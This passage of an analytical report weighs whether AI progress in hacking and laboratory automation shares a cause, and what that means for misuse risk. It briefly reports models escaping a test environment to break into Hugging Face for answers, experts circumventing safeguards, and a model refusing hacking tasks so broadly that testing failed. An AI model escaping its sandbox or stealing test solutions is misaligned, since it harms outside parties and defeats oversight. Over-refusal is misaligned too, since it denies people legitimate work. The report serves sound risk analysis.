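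The researchers also gave Astra a one-sentence hint on each of four other tasks in which every agent had got the main decision wrong. Each hint pointed to evidence Astra already had. Astra made the right main decision in all five tasks, and its average score on them rose from about 33% to 64%. Some of that rise could be luck, because the researchers picked tasks that Astra had failed and ran each hinted version only once. Rerunning the same tasks without hints would have shown how much of the rise was luck.

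Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably recall it. However, the hint to separate causes from factors that merely accompany them also gave Astra a rule for choosing experiments, which it had lacked. So the result is good evidence that missing facts were not the main problem, but it doesn't show whether the missing judgement is general or specific to biology.

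Other reasons for caution are that the laboratory's decision may not always have been the best one, and that Gamow Labs sells this kind of data. Sol didn't take the test, so Astra's 3% on experiment design could be an improvement from 0%.

Astra's weakness here is surprising after Zero Energy, where it formed hypotheses about the network and designed experiments to test them. It may be better at judging experiments on computers than in biology. Or it may judge both equally badly, but on a network it can try its second choice a few seconds after the first fails, while on LabBench it gets one choice and sees no result. To find out which is true, researchers could stop a cyber attack halfway, ask the agent to rank its next steps, and score the ranking without letting it continue.

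### Success without scientific reasoning

A much larger experiment suggests that agents can succeed at scientific work without handling evidence well. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Some domains, such as molecular simulation, had a known procedure to follow. In others, such as identifying the ions in a simulated solution, the agent had to form hypotheses and design tests to choose between them.

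The agents did well at guided procedures and worse when they had to work out an unknown answer. In 68% of runs, the agent collected a result but didn't use it. In 53% it made a claim it never tested, and it changed its mind because of contradicting evidence in only 26%. The agents reasoned similarly whether the task was to follow a procedure or test a hypothesis.

Showing an agent the first one or two steps of an earlier success was enough to improve its results in one of the procedural domains. In the domains that required hypotheses, an agent improved only if it saw almost the whole solution.

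The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b, all much older than Astra, so the percentages probably don't describe current agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the steps in the runs, including its own. Ignoring a result isn't always a mistake, since agents did so most often (82% of runs) in the procedural domains, where they were most successful.

The differences between the better and worse models matter more for the common-cause hypothesis. Ríos-García and colleagues found that the better models recalled more relevant knowledge and carried out procedures more accurately, but structured their reasoning in a similar way to the worse ones. If that also holds for newer models, better knowledge and execution could raise scores in many fields without any improvement in testing and revising beliefs. The comparison covers only three models, so it is a weak basis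 for a trend.

### Feedback

An agent can usually find out quickly and cheaply whether an exploit worked. DeepTech contrasts this with biology and chemistry, where someone has to prepare and measure a sample, and clumsy handling or a badly adjusted instrument can distort the result. Developers can therefore give a model far more practice at hacking than at laboratory work during training, and the model can make far more attempts during a hacking task.

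The median run in which GPT-6 Astra took over Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours. At one command every ten seconds, that would be enough time for about 15,000 attempts, each informed by the last. The plates in Ginkgo's automated laboratory usually incubated for 20 hours, so only two rounds of experiments would fit in the same time. A laboratory can test hundreds of mixtures in each round, but it can't use the results from some to choose others in the same round.

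Laboratory feedback is also noisy, and an agent that mistakes noise in one bright well for a real improvement will pursue the wrong mixtures. The earlier formula for the number of test tasks also gives the number of copies an experimenter needs of each mixture, with the variance between identical wells in place of *p* × (1 − *p*). Even after Ginkgo's staff had reduced the variation, identical wells typically differed by 17%. With four copies of each mixture, an agent could therefore reliably detect only differences of about 34% or more, and it would need 46 copies of each to detect a 10% improvement.

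AI Scientists' Last Exam tested seven models by connecting them to two automated laboratories, where they adjusted mixtures of liquids to reach a target colour or acidity and performed related tasks. The test included 4,079 real experiments. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 at optimising mixtures in simulation but 16.46 on real equipment. Most tasks allowed only 12 rounds, and no model met the strict target in 54 attempts at mixtures of eight ingredients.

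GPT-5.5 produced both the simulated and the laboratory scores, so a change in general ability can't explain the gap between them. The gap must come from the equipment, the noise, or differences between the tasks. A developer who measured only the simulated score would greatly overestimate what the model could do in a laboratory. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.53 in simulation, which leaves little room to show any improvement on GPT-5.5.

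The researchers also made the pipetting slightly inaccurate partway through some runs without telling the models. The models got back to the target in 12 of the 20 affected runs. Gemini, the best at ordinary optimisation, did not recover in any of its three runs. Claude repeated an old mixture, saw that the result had changed and concluded that something was wrong with the system, but kept combining data from before and after the change until the last round. Kimi noticed the same kind of discrepancy but dismissed it as noise.

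Simulated feedback would be a cheap substitute for laboratory feedback if it were accurate enough. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tested whether a language model could simulate a laboratory. It gave the model requests that real laboratories had made and compared the model's answers with the laboratories' records. The answers deviated from the record on 41% of requests when the model had only the task description, and on 14% when it also had the raw materials. An agent that practised in such a simulator would sometimes learn to exploit its mistakes.

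Even an accurate measurement checks only part of the work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can follow the correct protocol, get a real result and still invent an explanation for it. This matters more in research, where the explanation is often the goal, than in hacking, where someone who gains control of a program usually doesn't need to know why the exploit worked.

### Hands, eyes and equipment

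Some obstacles in the laboratory have little to do with feedback. As the resin in one of the Last Exam's tasks became thicker, the success rate for measuring it out fell from 86.9% to 32.9%. Better planning helps only if the agent knows how thick liquids behave in a pipette. Experimenters usually learn this by handling such liquids, and this tacit knowledge is hard to write down.

A lack of tacit knowledge only partly explains why novices struggled with laboratory work when using models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the conversations from a 2025 trial of novices doing such work and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Newer models gave correct advice more often, so part of what looked like a physical barrier was a weakness in the models that was already disappearing.

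Equipment is a harder limit to overcome. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that automated laboratories depended on robotics, databases and specialised programs before anyone added a language model, and still do. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) finds that the systems with the most independent reasoning rely on people to run their physical experiments, while those that complete the whole cycle without people work only on computers. A new model can use an existing computer network on the day of its release, but a laboratory may need months of engineering before it can make full use of the same model.

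### Can a common cause explain unequal gains?

Defenders of the common-cause hypothesis can accept all of this. If laboratory work has many failures of its own, as in the failure-rate model, then removing the failures it shares with hacking will improve hacking much more than laboratory work. This fits several of the results well. Astra gained a lot on ReproBAIT, which has few physical or perceptual obstacles, and little where it lacked information about molecules. The hypothesis can't explain why Astra lost six points on World-Class Biology, since removing shared failures should never make a model worse, but some other change in training could have caused the loss.

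The same reply could fit almost any result. A defender of the hypothesis could attribute a large laboratory gain to better goal pursuit, a small gain to obstacles in the laboratory, and no gain to larger obstacles. The hypothesis is untestable if the only evidence for these obstacles is the disappointing score they are supposed to explain.

To avoid this, defenders would have to estimate the obstacles before seeing the new model's results. They could examine the older model's failures and classify each as shared, such as forgetting a requirement, or specific to the laboratory, such as misreading an image. If a fraction *s* of the failures are shared, removing all of them can lengthen the tasks the model completes by at most:

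1 / (1 − *s*)

If a tenth of Sol's laboratory failures were shared, better goal pursuit could let Astra handle tasks at most 11% longer. If four-fifths were shared, it could let Astra handle tasks up to five times as long. A gain well above the limit would mean something else had improved, and a very small gain when *s*, the shared fraction, was large would count against the hypothesis.

Another test would be to give both models the relevant facts, accurate readings of images and reliable equipment, to remove the obstacles specific to laboratory work. If the hypothesis is right, the newer model's lead should then grow. Suppose that at each step Astra has a 0.2% chance of failing for reasons common to hacking and laboratory work, Sol has a 1% chance, and both have a further 2% chance of failing for reasons specific to the laboratory. On a task of 100 steps, Sol would succeed about 5% of the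 time and Astra about 11%. If the help cut the laboratory-specific rate to 0.2% for both, Sol would succeed about 30% of the time and Astra about 67%, so Astra's lead would grow from 6 percentage points to 37.

The tasks would have to involve little code, because otherwise Astra's better programming could produce the same pattern. LabBench would be a reasonable place to start. Gamow Labs could give Sol and Astra the same tasks several times, with and without background information that doesn't reveal how to choose between experiments. If Sol then did as well as Astra, it would be hard to argue that the ability behind Astra's jump in hacking was general.

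## What does each explanation imply for misuse risk?

If general goal pursuit explains progress in both hacking and laboratory automation, a developer that trains a better office assistant may also be training a better hacker and a better laboratory assistant. If the two skills are separate, the developer can test and restrict each one on its own. Neither explanation is enough to establish how dangerous a model is, because whether anyone gets hurt depends on more than the model's ability.

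### Capability, uplift and risk

Capability is what a model can do alone, and nearly all the scores for hacking and laboratory work measure it. Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than with a stated alternative, such as the internet. Risk is the chance of harm, weighted by its severity. It also depends on how many people want to cause harm, what equipment they have and how well their targets can defend themselves.

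A very capable model can provide no uplift to an expert who would have chosen the same experiment anyway. A model can also cause harm without providing uplift to anyone. According to CSIS's summary of OpenAI's preliminary account, models in an internal hacking evaluation escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to obtain the test's solutions.

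CSIS connects capability with risk through the image of a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular person or group. The ladder is whatever they can use to reach it, such as expertise, money, materials and access. Suppose a harmful project takes ten rungs, and a model can supply four of them. A novice who starts with two rungs reaches six and still can't complete the project. A trained team that starts with seven may need only three of the model's four, so the model makes only the team more dangerous, even though the novice gains more rungs.

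A model can supply most of what a hacking operation requires because the whole operation takes place on computers, whereas in biology someone still has to provide materials, a laboratory and practical skill. CSIS gives the example of researchers who used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 designs, 16 of which worked, but this took experts, specially adapted models and a lot of laboratory work.

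Even in hacking, greater capability doesn't automatically lead to more harm. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, wrote in mid-September that attacks using previously unknown flaws had not yet increased. Sanabria's best guess at the reason was that criminals could still make easy money from flaws that were years old. Six weeks later, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures known as "Black October". But disclosures are ambiguous evidence of harm, because they also come from defenders who find and report flaws.

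### What the uplift trials found

The largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit from models on its main outcome. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to complete, without instruction, five tasks that modelled the laboratory work of producing a virus. The virus was a type used to deliver genes, not one that causes disease. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use frontier models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

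Only four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, so the trial could have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

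Models appeared more useful on easier goals. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the model group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models raise a novice's success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). This analysis is weaker evidence than the planned comparison because they added it after seeing how few people had finished. But it makes a very large effect unlikely, at least for models from mid-2025.

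Uplift has been much larger on written tasks. AISI found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with non-experts who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the chance of success itself rose by a smaller factor. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 0.25. The model group's odds would then have been 1.175, which is a 54% chance of success, or 2.7 times the internet group's chance.

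In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, spending up to 13 hours on the most involved ones. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. But the models alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that many novices used them badly.

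The trials have largely neglected experts, for whom uplift may matter most. A literature search in mid-2026 found eleven trials, only two of them in a wet lab. Both tested novices, and one had just ten participants. Experts have so far taken part only in trials on paper. In one, Anthropic had biologists with doctorates write plans, and those with access to models scored 0.64 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully viable. Still, experts start with more skill, so a modest uplift could help them overcome an obstacle that novices can't reach.

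### Why high scores and weak laboratory results can both be true

Experts write benchmark questions, so they use the right technical terms and include the relevant details. A novice has to work out what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong, and carry out the procedure by hand. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with models ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones, because the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Forty percent of these participants never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

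Participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture. But AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed at hard wet-lab tasks. Neither result shows whether using the model more helps, because participants chose how much to use it, and both persistent people and people who are stuck may use it more.

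Simple arithmetic explains part of the gap. Suppose 20% of novices can produce a workable plan with the internet and 54% can with a model, but only a tenth of those with a workable plan have the manual skill to carry it out. Then 2% of the first group and 5.4% of the second would succeed. In groups the size of the trial's, that is one or two people compared with about four, and the difference could easily be due to chance. A written test would detect the whole difference between 20% and 54%.

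Agents that ran the equipment could change this. If robots did the manual work and 60% of workable plans succeeded, the success rates would be 12% and 32%. The same planning advantage would produce 20 more successes per hundred people, instead of three or four. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to models connected to tools that automate laboratory work. They add that newer models built for biology make fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols. Even without robots, the trial may therefore underestimate what current models can add.

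Even if automation removed the need for manual skill, a person would need access to an automated laboratory, whose owner can check who the customers are and refuse a job. At Ginkgo, staff wrote the robots' instructions and decided which new reagents to buy, so anyone with a harmful project would have had to get it past them, whereas a hacker needs no such cooperation.

### If general goal pursuit explains most of the gains

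Under the common-cause hypothesis, a jump in one domain is an early warning of gains in the other. Hacking tests are faster and cheaper to run, so the warning would usually come from them. The warning would be imprecise because the gain in laboratory work depends on how many laboratory failures share causes with hacking failures. For example, GPT-6 Astra's jump in hacking came with a large gain in reading laboratory data and none in predicting which viral shells assemble properly. After such a jump, it would be sensible to repeat the long laboratory tests promptly rather than assume that biological risk had grown by the same amount.

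Ordinary product improvements would carry risk too. Surge AI's model became better at software engineering after practising office work. If office practice also improves hacking and the choice of experiments, a developer could raise both without training on hazardous examples. A company that ran its safety tests only after training a model on security or biology would miss these gains. It would do better to run them after a large rise in a general measure, such as the time horizon.

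Withholding hazardous data may protect less if the ability is general, depending on whether an agent can find what its developer left out. In the earlier invented example, the new model had a 0.2% chance per step of failing for shared reasons and a 2% chance of failing for laboratory-specific reasons, so it could complete 32 steps half the time. Suppose filtering its training data doubles the laboratory-specific rate.

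| | Laboratory-specific failures per step | 50% length |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 0.020 | 32 steps |
| Filtering, and the agent can't fill the gaps | 0.040 | 17 steps |
| Filtering, but the agent fills three-quarters of the gaps by searching | 0.025 | 26 steps |

In the second row, filtering cuts the length nearly in half. For the old model, which had more shared failures, the same filter would cut it by only 40%, from 23 steps to 14. So missing knowledge limits a model more as its general goal pursuit improves, provided the knowledge stays missing. In the third row, most of the protection disappears because a more capable agent is good at finding missing information. Filtering out widely published knowledge would therefore achieve little, but keeping unpublished data private could still matter a great deal.

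### If the skills are separate

If domain-specific skill matters most, separate tests for each domain are enough. The tasks a developer trained a model to do would be a good guide to its dangers, and a jump in hacking ability would be no reason to hold back a tool for biologists. Developers could also sell a capable general agent while leaving hazardous data and practice out of its training.

AISI reports early evidence that removing certain harmful data sources can prevent a model from learning harmful capabilities without damaging its benign ones. But it adds that it is unclear how targeted or effective the technique can be in practice.

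If a skill is easy to leave out of a model, it may also be easy to add later. In the CTF-Dojo experiment, fewer than 500 practice runs raised an open model's hacking score by about ten percentage points. Anyone who can modify a model could give it similar practice. If hacking and laboratory skills are separate, a closed model would be easier to secure, but the separation would provide much less protection once a model's weights were public. Filtering training data might stay effective for longer against laboratory skills, since useful laboratory data is often expensive to produce.

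### If coding is the link

If better coding explains both gains, risk should rise first where people do biology through software. Much of that work uses specialised biological models, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. Using them well often requires knowing both biology and programming.

Biosecurity researchers used to distinguish between chatbots, which might help novices, and specialised biological models, which might help experts do something worse. That distinction no longer holds when a general agent can operate the specialised model. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents can make it easier for people to use such models, modify them and build new ones.

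Building a biological model takes far less effort than building a frontier model. In four months, three graduate students built an open model that matched AlphaFold 3's accuracy. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 today. But the experimental data it learned from took decades to collect and cost about $12 billion. If data is the main obstacle, even much better programming adds little. Righetti and colleagues think data may well be a strong obstacle, but they expect its importance to vary between biological problems in ways that are hard to predict.

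Some developers of biological models leave data about dangerous viruses out of training as a safeguard. In a small demonstration, an AI engineer with no background in biology used a coding agent to partly reverse such a safeguard. The evidence is limited because the demonstration had no comparison group, the improvement on new data was not statistically significant, and other public models already performed better at the same task. Still, it makes it doubtful that safeguards will last if they rely on programming being difficult. Righetti and colleagues therefore recommend checking the identity of people who use the most powerful biological models, restricting access to new hazardous datasets, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

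*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reaches similar conclusions. It points out that an agent could increase risk without advancing biology, by making existing tools usable by more people. It recommends testing agents and biological tools in combination, since each may look harmless alone. Monitoring would also have to change, because the signs of misuse by an agent may be spread over many uses of tools, pieces of code and downloads, whereas a single request and reply may reveal misuse of a chatbot. The brief draws on experts' opinions and other groups' research, not on new measurements, so it is better evidence of what might happen than of how likely it is.

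The coding explanation is more reassuring about hands-on work. If it is right, better coding would improve robot code, but it would not improve a novice's technique or the model's judgement about which experiment to run next. A coding benchmark would be a useful early warning for computational biology, but a poor one for other laboratory work.

### If computation or measurement explains the pattern

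If newer models do better mainly because they use more computation at test time, the price of computation largely determines who can misuse them. Evaluators would need to test models with the largest budget a serious attacker could afford. That budget may not need to be large. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek got less far. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox at about $1,000 each.

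If the pattern is an artefact of measurement, safety labels could understate or overstate the risk. A model could make a dangerous gain in biology that a saturated test doesn't detect, or it could seem dangerous at hacking only because the test's answers were in its training data. New tests would be more useful than stricter limits based on the old ones.

### How current safeguards fit these explanations

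OpenAI sets separate thresholds for hacking and biology. This fits the separate-skills explanation best, but it is also reasonable under the common-cause hypothesis, because the harms and obstacles differ between the two domains. Under that hypothesis, the only addition needed is new tests in one domain when a model crosses a threshold in the other.

GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical threshold for its hacking ability, but some of the protections OpenAI introduced with it are not specific to hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation during development, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users have it use tools. OpenAI also trained Astra to be more cautious about requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. If one ability underlies both hacking and laboratory automation, general measures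 like these are a better use of effort than a separate filter for each subject.

Anthropic instead released one underlying model under two names in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2. Restricting access makes sense if a developer can't remove the hazardous ability without damaging the useful one. But the arrangement is not evidence for a common cause, because a company whose model had two entirely separate skills might do the same to avoid the cost of training a second model.

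Neither company can count on safeguards improving as models do. AISI found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to misuse, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation. Safeguards improve where developers work on them, which so far has mostly been in biology. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to get around one leading model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours for another, released six months later. Progress was much more limited for other kinds of misuse. If hacking and laboratory skills improved from a common cause, a general gain would raise ability in every domain at once, but protection would improve only where developers had worked on it.

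### How long until anyone can download it?

These safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer can't monitor or withdraw private copies. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as the best open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones.

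Anthropic tried to use that time by giving selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Within about five months, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could also build complete exploits by itself. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other evaluators have also found short lags.

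AISI compared the earlier GLM-5.2's results on short hacking tasks and on The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, covers both hacking and overall capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of hacking tests, and Epoch AI has a separate estimate for general capability. The newest comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), uses three new cyber ranges.

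| Evaluator and domain | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Barry, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, new cyber ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, overall | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

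For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months between open-weight models and the leading models on hacking. Even if the lag stays constant, open-weight models keep becoming more capable. If the cyber time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, open-weight models seven months behind the leader can handle tasks just over a third as long, and seven months later they can do what the leader does today.

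GLM-5.2 was further behind on the long attack than on short tasks. That could mean open-weight models are weaker at general goal pursuit than at individual skills, but AISI can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI also gives the ranges less weight because there are few of them. If goal pursuit is the weakness, open-weight models should also trail by more on long laboratory projects than on written biology questions.

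No one has published a comparable estimate of the lag for biology, and AISI warns against inferring one from its hacking results. The nearest evidence is an assessment by the non-profit SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind two leading closed models on both hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

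Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. The same lag in biology would probably help defenders less. A software company can often fix a flaw and distribute the repair within weeks, but developing, testing and manufacturing a vaccine usually takes much longer than the lag.

### What restrictions cost

Defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. CSIS reports that in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. The Next Web reports that its defence used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, so keeping capable open-weight models off the market would also harm security.

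Refusals can also obstruct legitimate work. Claude Opus 4.7 refused hacking tasks so consistently that SaferAI could not finish testing it. The Frontier Model Forum cites a model whose new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave pointed to a possible route to treatment. Epoch AI found that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold. Biologists use language models for reading the literature, writing and coding, tasks that someone with a harmful project would also want help with.

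How much useful capability a restriction removes depends partly on which explanation is right. If the skills are separate, a developer can leave out the hazardous ones with little effect on the others. If they depend on one general ability, making a model worse at long harmful projects would also make it worse at long medical ones, so developers would have to restrict particular uses and users instead.

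That is difficult when nearly all users are legitimate. Suppose one in 10,000 sensitive biology requests comes from someone who intends harm, and a filter blocks that request along with 1% of the legitimate ones. The filter would block about 100 legitimate requests for each harmful one. This could be well worth it to prevent a pandemic, but not a minor theft. Identity checks would reduce the number of researchers blocked, though a large pharmaceutical company would probably find them easier to pass than a student or a small hospital's security team.
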